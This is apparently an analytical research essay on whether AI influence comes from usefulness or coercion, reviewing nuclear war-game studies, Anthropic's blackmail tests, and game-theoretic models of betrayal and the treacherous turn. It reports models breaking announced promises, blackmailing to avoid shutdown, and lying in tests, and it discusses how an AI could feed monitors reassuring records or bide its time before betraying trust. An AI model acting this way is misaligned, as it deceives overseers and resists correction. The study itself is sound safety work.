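### Telling a strategic helper from a sincere one

Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a one in ten chance that her AI helps only to gain influence. If a strategic helper and a sincere one would both do good work on every task she sees, then after a thousand days of good work the chance is still one in ten. An observation can change her estimate only if one kind of helper is more likely to produce it than the other.

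The difference should appear where helping costs the AI influence. The manager could ask it to write a manual that lets her staff run the computers without it, or to compare its own service with a cheaper rival's. A sincere helper would do this as well as it does anything else, while a strategic one would have a reason to leave gaps in the manual. With tasks of equal difficulty, she could measure

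D = quality of help that enlarges the AI's role − quality of help that shrinks it

D should be close to zero for a sincere helper. It should be above zero for a strategic helper that expects nobody to notice.

A D of zero is reassuring only if the AI could not tell that anyone would check, because an AI that was helping strategically and suspected a test would write an excellent manual. If D were high, the manager would know that the quality of the help depended on how it affected the AI's position, but would not know the AI's motive. A chatbot trained on users' approval might have learned to keep people coming back without having any aim of its own.

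Threats are also hard to interpret because the model may be playing a role. A language model that a researcher casts as the leader of a nuclear power may make threats because such leaders make them in the texts it was trained on. Its threats show that it can work out how to coerce a rival and that its training does not stop it from doing so in that role, but they are weak evidence of what it would do in a different role, such as a hospital technician.

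### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. All three models now have successors. The two fictional powers in the games were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

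In every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Any choice at the nuclear level also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed it up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

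The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model played 14 times, counting a game against its own copy as two.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use, or anything above it | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike, or anything above it | 64% | 29% | 36% |
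| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never attacked them. In one game, it wrote that such a threat showed resolve without using the weapons.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from symbolic ones to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices. The models de-escalated only by using less violence.

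### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Most reports of the study give a figure of 95 per cent, but they differ on what it measures. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies it to threats in the headline and to tactical nuclear use further down. *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* (Live Science) puts tactical use at about 75 per cent. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says the models "routinely" use battlefield nuclear weapons.

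The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21. The game in which neither side reached that level was evidently the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

The figure for use may be too high, because it counts everything from a limited tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender, and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning. A side that jumped straight to one of these would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these occurred in three different games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, a side used nuclear weapons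 in only 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. The paper's totals also include accidents, so some strikes may not have been a model's choice. The safest summary is that both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 20 of 21 games and that at least one side used nuclear weapons in most of them.

### How often the threats worked

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival stepped down the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 such threats and Claude only 34, but their success rates were nearly the same.

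Nuclear-level actions were no more effective, with rivals de-escalating after 25 per cent of them. After tactical nuclear use or anything above it, rivals de-escalated in 18 per cent of cases according to the paper's main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) according to an appendix. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a short account for general readers, applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical use instead of to all nuclear-level actions.

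These rates have no baseline. Rivals presumably stepped down in some turns when nobody had threatened them. If they did so 27 per cent of the time, the threats achieved nothing, but if they hardly ever did, the threats worked fairly often.

A model could also win a game by escalating, even if its opponent didn't back down. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, largely by escalating further than its rivals were willing to. Force was a good way to gain territory in these games, even though threats were a poor way to get compliance.

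### Promises kept at low stakes and broken at high ones

The models announced their actions separately from choosing them, so Payne could measure how often the two matched. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, its actions went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and near the top they did so 60 per cent of the time. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built up trust while little was at stake and exploited it later.

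The measurement exaggerates this contrast. An action counts as matching if it lies within 50 points of the announcement, and the conventional options lie close together. A model that announced artillery exchanges (60 points) and then launched all-out conventional war (100 points) would still count as matching. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond the announcement would usually count as a mismatch. If Payne applied the same rule at every level, some of Claude's reliability at low stakes comes from the spacing of the scale.

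The spacing does not explain why Claude's departures from its announcements at the higher levels were nearly all upward. In the middle band, it exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time and fell short of them 3 per cent of the time. Its written reasoning also supports part of Payne's reading. Before one large escalation, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected more restraint and that the move would take advantage of that mistake. This is good evidence that Claude was ready to exploit its rival's trust. It is weaker evidence that Claude had kept its earlier promises in order to build that trust, since it could have noticed the advantage without having planned it.

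Claude's rivals did not learn to distrust its announcements. The simulation showed each model what the other side had announced and done over the previous five turns, and showed major betrayals for longer. Even so, rivals rated Claude's announcements highly credible 51 per cent of the time and not credible only 8 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, usually after holding back while its rival advanced, but won six of eight when there was a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's restraint over the previous 18 turns. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full-scale war. On the final turn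 of another game, it reasoned that it was behind and would have no later turn in which to recover.

The deadline may not have caused all of this, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories, in which an enemy was about to launch a first strike or overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Either way, a supervisor who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged what it would do in the others.

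### How far the rules invited escalation

The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the sides had nothing to buy, sell or share, so a model that made a concession would have lost territory. The rules also discounted threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon. After that, the threats counted in full, so using a nuclear weapon early made later threats more valuable.

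The instructions also encouraged escalation. One of the two leaders had a reputation for unpredictable behaviour and a high tolerance for risk, and one scenario stated that success would require "decisive nuclear action". The results still have some value, but the experiment cannot show whether a model would prefer threats to trade, because trade was not an option.

Payne responds to a related worry, that the Cold War setting led the models to act out history. He argues that if it had, they would have behaved alike, and they did not. Claude's game against itself ended in a decisive defeat after seven turns, while GPT-5.2's game against itself never got beyond signalling in 40. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the rules and roles may still have made all of them more violent.

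*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. The classic works of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the published texts would have a distorted picture of how leaders behave. Panda and Reddie add that such games provide evidence about language models and very little about people.

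Their explanation seems plausible, though they did not test it. Even if it is right, it is only partly reassuring, because a model advising a real government would draw on the same texts. A model maintaining a hospital's computers would probably draw on quite different ones, which is a reason not to apply the results to ordinary work.

Leo Keay reports less alarming results in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He gave a model military doctrine and historical cases, required it to weigh escalation against restraint, and ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Most of the simulated wars ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay's commentary gives no rates, so it cannot be compared closely with Payne's results, but it suggests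 that models will often find reasons for restraint when told to consider it.

### The same kind of question, asked of an adviser

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 76 written crises. The options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of the answers recommended a nuclear threat, and fewer than 2 per cent recommended nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

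These rates are far lower than Payne's partly because they count answers, while Payne's count games. In an average game of Payne's tournament, two leaders played nearly 16 turns and made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The decisions were not independent, because each side reacted to the other, and this probably pushed the figure higher. The rules, roles and deadlines may explain much of the remaining difference.

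The advisers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use an average of 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. One would expect this difference if the models were predicting what a particular government would do, so it is harder to treat the threats as the models' own preference.

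A small follow-up is more informative about the choice between coercion and bargaining. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the questions with an extra option, "None of the above", which let a model propose something else. On questions about arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or refuse, models took the extra option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. In the crisis scenarios, they took it in 12 of 64 answers. Across both sets of questions, their proposals tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that models can look more uncompromising than they are when the listed options don't include a bargain.

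Neither study compared the models with human players. Jensen and colleagues cite one that did, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024). In its simulated conflict between the United States and China, the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. That study used older models and had no nuclear options.

### Games with more than one way to win

The computer game Civilization VI should be a better test of which route a model prefers, because a player can win through science, culture, religion, diplomacy or conquest, or by having the highest score at the end. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), models from four families played 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents. The models won three, all through science, which requires doing enough research to complete a series of space projects.

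A science victory most resembles Wentworth's description of capable agents solving their problems directly. It is neither prestige nor dominance, since a player can win this way without anyone's admiration or submission. But three wins is a very small sample. All the models had the same written advice on how to play, and some of the game reports they could request included an assessment of which kinds of victory looked achievable. Either could have steered them towards science. A player can also fight several wars on the way to a science victory, so the type of victory is weak evidence of how the models treated their neighbours.

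Four of the 23 games allowed only military victory, and the models won none of them. They also lost most of the games in which every route to victory was open, so these four losses don't show that the models were reluctant to fight.

The models were not very good at following any long-term strategy. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 foreseeable defeats, they had not checked during the last 20 turns. They carried out between 48 and 66 per cent of their own stated plans within the next ten turns, counting a partly completed plan as half. They may have had sensible reasons for abandoning some plans. Still, an agent would need to keep track of its rivals and its own intentions much better than these models did to gain influence patiently over hundreds of turns.

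The board game Diplomacy offers less choice. Players negotiate and form alliances, but they win by capturing territory, so an alliance is a step towards conquest rather than an alternative to it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) shows how much the instructions matter in such a game. The language models it tested were too passive at first. One of them, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9 per cent of the time. Prompts that called for more aggression and risk-taking reduced this to 40.8 per cent. With the most aggressive prompt, another model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

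The researchers suspect that the early passivity came from the models having seen too little writing about how to play, rather than from a preference for peace. The later aggression came from the prompt. Neither behavior is good evidence of what the models would do if they were free to choose.

The prisoner's dilemma comes closer to a choice between earning and taking. Both players do fairly well if they cooperate, but each can do better by cheating a partner who cooperates. When they play repeatedly, a player who cheats may lose the benefits of future cooperation. Payne summarises an earlier tournament that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, covering nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did badly as a result. Google's Gemini exploited partners who cooperated and retaliated against those who cheated, while Anthropic's Claude adapted its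 approach. These differences suggest that how an AI would choose depends on the model, even when the incentives are the same. However, the game leaves out most of what makes prestige possible, because neither player can teach the other or become more useful to it.

### Blackmail in an ordinary job

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail people without being instructed to threaten anyone. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

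Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail is coercion, and in some runs the models reasoned that they had to stay in operation to pursue their goal. The test is therefore closer than Payne's study to the case of an AI with an instrumental motive.

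Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails placed a damaging secret right next to an urgent threat and left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. A model trained on a lot of fiction might treat such a secret as something the plot requires it to use. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model made threats only because it thought it was in a story. But Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to suspect a test might also have made it more cautious. The comparison is also a reason to be wary of good test results, because a model that recognises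 a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning, repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Four models went through each scenario three times with the new method and three times with ordinary prompting, for a total of 48 runs. No model carried out the blackmail or the espionage in any run. Some answers in the blackmail scenario hit the length limit and broke off, but in each case the model had been refusing up to that point.

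The change from 2025 is striking, but each model faced the blackmail scenario only six times. A model that used blackmail in one run out of five would still avoid it in all six runs about a quarter of the time. The scenario had also been public for a year, so developers could have trained their models to refuse in it, and the models could have recognised it. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less widely known scenarios. The results are fair evidence that these four models no longer readily use blackmail in the original scenario, but much weaker evidence about how they would act in a new situation where a threat would be useful and they had no reason to suspect a test.

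AI developers and outside evaluators also disclosed unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026. In most of these, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took something covertly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a case closer to coercion, in which an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

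## When an agent that has earned trust would betray it

An agent that earns influence by being useful can still take more by force later. Prestige and dominance can be two stages of one plan, because trust brings access that lets the agent gain more from a betrayal. In the Second World War, for example, British intelligence turned German spies in Britain into double agents, had them build Berlin's trust by sending a good deal of accurate information, and in 1944 used them to mislead the German command about where the Allies would invade. Payne interpreted Claude's broken promises in his nuclear games in a similar way. An agent would decide when to betray in much the same way whether the betrayal was a lie, a theft or an attack.

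### An adviser who may be an enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision-maker who relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants good decisions, or an enemy, who wants bad ones. In each round the adviser reports something the decision-maker needs to know, and the decision-maker acts on it, then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others. An enemy could gain by lying in any round, but the lie would expose it and the decision-maker would stop listening. It therefore tends to tell the truth while little is at stake, which makes the decision-maker trust it more. It lies when the deception is worth more than everything it could still gain from being trusted.

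Trust grows faster when an enemy would be more likely to have lied already. Suppose the decision-maker initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that in minor rounds a friend would always tell the truth and an enemy would do so half the time. One true report raises the probability that the agent is a friend from 50 to 67 per cent, a second raises it to 80 and a third to 89. A single lie reduces it to zero. But if an enemy would be patient enough never to lie in minor rounds, the probability would stay at 50 per cent, just as the hospital manager learned nothing about her AI from a thousand days of good work.

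People may still do well to rely on such an adviser. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) considers a board that chooses a chairman, perhaps for a trade union club, in each of five terms. A dull candidate gives the board a payoff of 0.5 a term. An efficient one gives it 1 if he follows the policy it wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board puts the chance that the efficient candidate shares its aims at one in three. If he doesn't, he gets 2 for a term in which he follows the board's policy, 3 for a term in which he betrays the board, and 1 for a term spent out of office, doing as he likes.

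For a single term, the board would choose the dull candidate. Over five terms, the game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side has a reason to abandon) in which the board risks choosing the efficient candidate.

| Term | What a hostile chairman does | Chance, in the board's view, that he is friendly | Board's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Behaves well | 1/3 | 1 a term |
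| 4 | Behaves well half the time | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Betrays the board if it chooses him | 1/2 if he behaved well in term 4, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |

The board can expect about 4.2 from the efficient man over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate, even though it thinks the efficient man is probably hostile. It learns nothing about him in the first three terms and relies on his incentives rather than his character. A hostile chairman also does well, since he can expect 10 instead of the 5 he would get if the board knew his aims.

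The board's success depends on a betrayal doing it little harm, leaving it only half a point worse off than the dull candidate would. If the chairman could use his last term to destroy the union, four terms of good service would not make up for it.

Suspicion can also distort the advice of an honest adviser. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a biased adviser who wants the same decision whatever the facts. Anyone who recommends that decision therefore looks a little more biased, even if events prove the recommendation right. The hospital's AI might conclude that the computers need more processing time. An AI that wanted influence would ask for more in any case, so an honest one that wants people to heed its later advice has a reason not to ask. If it cares enough about its later advice, the manager learns nothing from what it says about processing time. Morris finds that the same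 suspicion makes a biased adviser lie less and helps the decision-maker identify one, so the decision-maker may gain or lose overall. An AI that declines extra power could be building trust in order to gain influence later, or it could be honest and protecting its reputation.

### What continued trust is worth

Sobel's enemy compares the gain from one betrayal with the value of everything it could still get by cooperating. As an illustration, let cooperation bring an agent 10 in each period, and let it value next period's income at nine-tenths of the same income now (a discount factor of 0.9). If it expects cooperation to go on indefinitely, the value of cooperating is

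10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

The agent gains from a betrayal that ends the cooperation only if the betrayal brings more than 100. Unlike the thief in Thompson's one-time choice between trade and theft, this agent needs no threat of punishment, because the prospect of losing the relationship is enough to deter it.

With n periods left, the value falls to 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9), which is 65.1 with ten periods left, 27.1 with three and 10 with one. An agent that expected to continue indefinitely would therefore lose from a betrayal worth 50, while an agent with three periods left would gain from it, even if both had the same goals and the same opportunity.

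AI developers replace their models often, so a model with long-term aims might well expect to be in the second position. In Morris's model, an adviser in its last period has no reason to protect its reputation. GPT-5.2 was much more violent in Payne's games when there was a deadline, which is consistent with this pattern.

Uncertainty about the retirement date would help somewhat. If a developer had a one in three chance of retiring the model after each period, the model would last three periods on average. Cooperation would be worth 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 25 for as long as the model was in service. With a fixed date three periods away, the value of cooperation would fall from 27.1 to 19 and then to 10. A betrayal worth 15 would be worth more than cooperation in the last period before a fixed date, but never under the uncertain one.

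Replacement matters less to an agent that cares about results and not its own survival. Bostrom points out that an AI might accept being switched off if it expected its developers to give the next system similar goals. In the example, the successor would keep earning the 10 a period, and the value of cooperation would stay near 100. A model that cared only about its present task would also fit Sobel's story poorly. It would have no future trust to protect, but it would have had no strategic reason to build trust either, so its good behaviour would have to come from its training.

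### Growing stronger and waiting longer

Greater capability changes both the gain from betrayal and the value of continued trust, as it changes the gains from both theft and trade. It makes betrayal likelier only if the gain from betrayal grows faster than the value of trust. Suppose an agent could gain 60 by betrayal, and continued trust is worth 100 to it. If an upgrade doubles both, they become 120 and 200, and the agent still does better by cooperating. If each upgrade instead triples the gain from betrayal and doubles the value of trust, they become 180 and 200 after one upgrade, so cooperating is still better. After two, they are 540 and 400, and the agent does better by betraying.

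People's trust in an agent and the agent's strength will often grow together, because the permissions that make an agent more useful are also the ones it could abuse. But trust can bring an agent only what people are willing to give, and most people would never give an AI certain things, such as permanent control of a country's army. An agent that wanted something of this kind would eventually gain much more from added strength than from added trust.

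An agent that would already gain from betrayal may still wait for a better opportunity. If it could gain 150 by betraying now or 200 by betraying next period, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 200 = 190, so it waits. Its restraint would then not be evidence of loyalty.

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied this problem for governments, which must decide whether to risk a double agent today or save him for a more important event. He warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. A likely reason is that an opponent who is saving up a deception behaves predictably in the meantime. Axelrod also suggests that better observation may increase the potential for surprise. For example, an AI that knew what its monitors recorded could give them months of reassuring records before betraying them.

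Patience can help even an agent that nobody trusts. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secret information and whom the target knows to be an adversary. A spy who has the information leaves it unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target grows less careful. The temptation to use it rises until the spy gives in, which reveals that the spy had it. An AI that had found a flaw in its restrictions could likewise leave the flaw alone while people gave it more to do.

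A widely used AI would have a further reason to wait, because its copies share a reputation. If one copy steals, people may stop trusting all of them, whereas a hospital technician who steals ruins only her own career. Suppose 50 hospitals use a model, and its place in each is worth 100 units to it. A betrayal that gained 300 at one hospital would tempt a copy that cared only about that hospital, but copies with a common goal would lose all 50 places, worth 5,000. Such a model would be very reliable in small matters and dangerous only when it could gain something enormous, probably by acting in many places at once.

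People can respond by limiting how much an AI could gain from any one betrayal. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a repeated game of advice in which one side controls the stakes. A hospital manager in that position could try to keep the AI's largest possible gain from betrayal below what keeping its job is worth to it. She could also raise the stakes slowly, which would expose an impatient enemy while little could be lost. A patient enemy would behave well until the stakes were high enough, so the limit protects her better than the slow increase does.

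### The treacherous turn

Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the result a treacherous turn. An AI whose goals conflict with people's behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. As it becomes more intelligent, it understands this better, so its behaviour improves. Once people can no longer stop it, it attacks without warning.

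In Bostrom's illustration, driverless vehicles and military drones at first cause accidents because the AI controlling them has poor judgement. Each smarter generation causes fewer accidents, and people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Developers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment and release it because it cooperates. The safety record is accurate, but all of it comes from a period when cooperating was the best strategy for both friendly and hostile systems.

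The treacherous turn is harsher than Sobel's model in one respect. Sobel's decision-maker can stop listening after the betrayal, so the enemy loses all further influence by lying. Bostrom's AI waits until it no longer needs anyone's trust, so losing that trust does it no harm, and people have no later round in which to use what they have learned.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how an AI could earn trust and then betray it. A fictional American company uses a system called Agent-4 for most of its AI research. Its staff find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, but the company keeps using it for fear of losing a race with China. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gives such good advice that business and government leaders come to rely on it for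 almost everything. It makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two countries sign a peace treaty that depends on a new AI, which serves the two systems instead of the governments. By 2030 robots run a fast-growing economy, and the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are an obstacle to building more factories and solar panels.

In this scenario, the value of people's trust drops towards zero once robots can do everything that people did, while the gain from violence does not suddenly jump. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it is not evidence that they would, since its authors chose the assumptions. In a second ending, the company slows down, confirms the deception and replaces Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning people can follow, and these systems do not seize power.

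A treacherous turn also requires an AI to learn to hide its intentions before it is ever caught acting on them. The known behaviour of recent systems does not fit this well. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, lied and exceeded its instructions in internal tests, where it had little to gain and risked its own release. That looks more like bad habits or poor judgement than patience. However, people hear only about deceptions that fail, and a system that was biding its time would leave no such record. These cases are therefore evidence against a patient strategy in the models that were caught, but much weaker evidence about other models.

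### Why a trusted agent might never turn

An AI that still needed people's work would lose much of it by attacking them, as in Thompson's models. This protection is strong as long as the need lasts, but in *AI 2027* the need disappears.

Rival systems could make betrayal less attractive by exposing a plot, helping people to resist it or taking over the traitor's customers. But competition also lowers what each system earns by honest work and makes its replacement more likely, so each has less to lose by betraying. In the running example, if competition cut the agent's income from 10 to 4 a period, continued trust would be worth 40 instead of 100. Rivals could also join the plot, as they do in *AI 2027*.

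The risk of discovery raises the gain an agent would require before betraying people's trust, as it did for Carlsmith's employee, but only when people do find out. In Sobel's model they learn the truth after every round, whereas the tenant who asks about her lease may never learn it. An AI could deceive people in such matters without losing their trust, so it would not need to wait for high stakes. A long series of small deceptions that nobody can check may therefore be a more realistic danger than Sobel's single lie.

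Finally, an agent's peaceful position may already be so good that force would add little. For example, an agent might value resources at their square root, so that each additional unit matters less than the one before. If it peacefully receives 81 of the 100 units available, its position is worth 9 and total control would be worth 10. If failure would leave it with nothing, force is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 90 per cent. With 25 units, worth 5, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

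Salonen and Wiberg similarly suggest that a sufficiently attractive post may keep an able revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his ideology. He behaves well only while the post remains attractive, so somebody has to keep it that way. A good position also wouldn't restrain an agent that was nearly certain to succeed in taking control, because, as Carlsmith argues about easy takeovers, a slight preference for control would be enough to motivate the attempt.

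### Whether admired people turn to force

Some popular leaders have used force to stay in power as their terms neared an end. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte won the French presidency in 1848 with about three-quarters of the vote. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and in July 1851 parliament declined to change it. That December, with about five months left in office, he sent in troops and dissolved the assembly, and a year later he became emperor. The timing fits the discounting example. But he owed much of his popularity to his uncle's name, and many presidents have left office on schedule, so the case shows only that a leader can win power through popular support and then keep it by force.

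Psychologists and anthropologists have proposed conditions that make betrayal more likely. Lenfesty and Morgan (2019), in *By Reverence, Not Fear*, note that followers can withdraw prestige as well as grant it, which gives admired people a reason to stay generous. They add that leaders sometimes use prestige to exploit followers. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* argues that providing benefits takes resources, so leaders gain by becoming coercive when they can get away with it, which is easier when followers cannot leave. The paper presents this as a prediction about leaders in general, not only those who rose through prestige. It would make the dependence that Emerson described a warning sign, whatever the leader had been like before.

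*The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010) reports experiments on how leaders behave when their position is insecure. Most leaders acted in the group's interest. But when the hierarchy was unstable, those with a strong desire for dominance protected their own power instead. They withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and kept a capable one from influencing the task. Leaders with little desire for dominance did not do this, even when their own rank was insecure. These methods were closer to sabotage than to threats, and the experiments don't show whether someone who had earned her rank through admiration would start to intimidate people when she was about to lose it.

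The selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group. This is encouraging, but it also gives an insecure leader a reason to invent a rival. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* argues that high-ranking people gain the most from exaggerating threats to the group, because a frightened group works harder and is less likely to unite against them. An AI adviser with instrumental reasons to want power could similarly protect its position, without using force or improving its work, by overstating the danger from other AI systems.

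Open coercion risks resistance that this kind of manipulation avoids. People often form coalitions against coercive leaders but seldom against admired ones, according to *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020). An admired leader who begins to threaten people may therefore provoke resistance that she never faced before. Cheng also reports that followers forgive more rule-breaking in leaders with prestige, because they trust those leaders' morals. That would give a trusted leader some protection early in a betrayal, when resistance would be easiest.

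The two routes may also appeal to people with different attitudes to time. *Playing the Social Game* (2017), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, measured how strongly 120 people wanted dominance and prestige. The participants then rated two methods in each of eight workplace and social scenarios, one based on skill or merit and the other on threats or manipulation. People who wanted dominance were more willing than others to use coercive methods, whatever the goal. People who wanted prestige were slightly more interested in gaining positions and resources that would give them control, the opposite of what the study had predicted. They were no more reluctant than others to use coercive methods.

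The dissertation interprets this as a difference between immediate and long-term control. Coercion gets compliance now, while a reputation, an office or a budget brings influence for years. If that is right, a person who wants prestige resembles a patient agent, one with a high discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation worth 10 a period is worth 100 in total, but at 0.5 it is worth only 20, so a less patient agent would betray for a much smaller gain.

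The dissertation acknowledges that the evidence for this interpretation is weak. The idea came after the original predictions had partly failed, and the study did not measure patience. The unexpected result for prestige was also small (0.054, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.104). Coercive methods were so unpopular that participants may simply have wanted to look decent. By the model's estimate, someone would need a desire for dominance more than seven standard deviations above average to like these methods as much as the alternatives.

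In the dissertation, people who wanted respect also tended to want control, with a correlation of 0.40. *Dominance and Prestige* describes some studies that found a positive relation between using the two strategies and others that found none. Someone with a strong wish for admiration may therefore still use coercion. If that wish does make people more patient, they may only be holding out for a larger gain.

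## Whether influence earned by usefulness is benign

An AI that never betrayed the people who trusted it could still gain great influence over their lives. On the optimistic view, this would be harmless because people would grant the influence freely, get something in return, and withdraw the influence when the benefits stopped.

### The case for welcoming it

*The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) collects accounts of societies whose leaders rely mainly on this kind of influence. On the Andaman Islands, young men attached themselves to a man who hunted well, gave generously and kept his temper. They brought him presents and helped him cut canoes. In Melanesia, leaders known as Big Men won followers through their skill at gardening, public speaking, war and magic. A Big Man organised his followers' work and could then give away what it produced. He held no office, so he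 kept his position only as long as people chose to follow him. His main following rarely exceeded 80 people.

An AI's users seem to be in an even better position. Someone who no longer finds a chatbot useful can close the window, and a firm can cancel its contract. If influence lasts only as long as usefulness does, an AI that wants influence has to stay useful.

Followers may also benefit by becoming more cooperative with one another. Henrich and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when a prestigious leader has this effect. The people in the model learn in childhood either to help with joint tasks, such as turtle hunts, or to leave the work to others, and they tend to learn from those who have done well. As adults they form groups with one leader each. The leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader with probability p, and otherwise does what he or she learned in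 childhood. Everyone who helps pays a cost c and creates a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. A copied habit lasts, so that the follower can pass it on, with probability s. In a large group, helping spreads if

s p² b > c

Here p² is the chance that two followers picked at random have both copied the leader. Copying makes some groups mostly helpful and others mostly idle, so helpers tend to share in the work of other helpers. They do better as a result, and the next generation learns from them.

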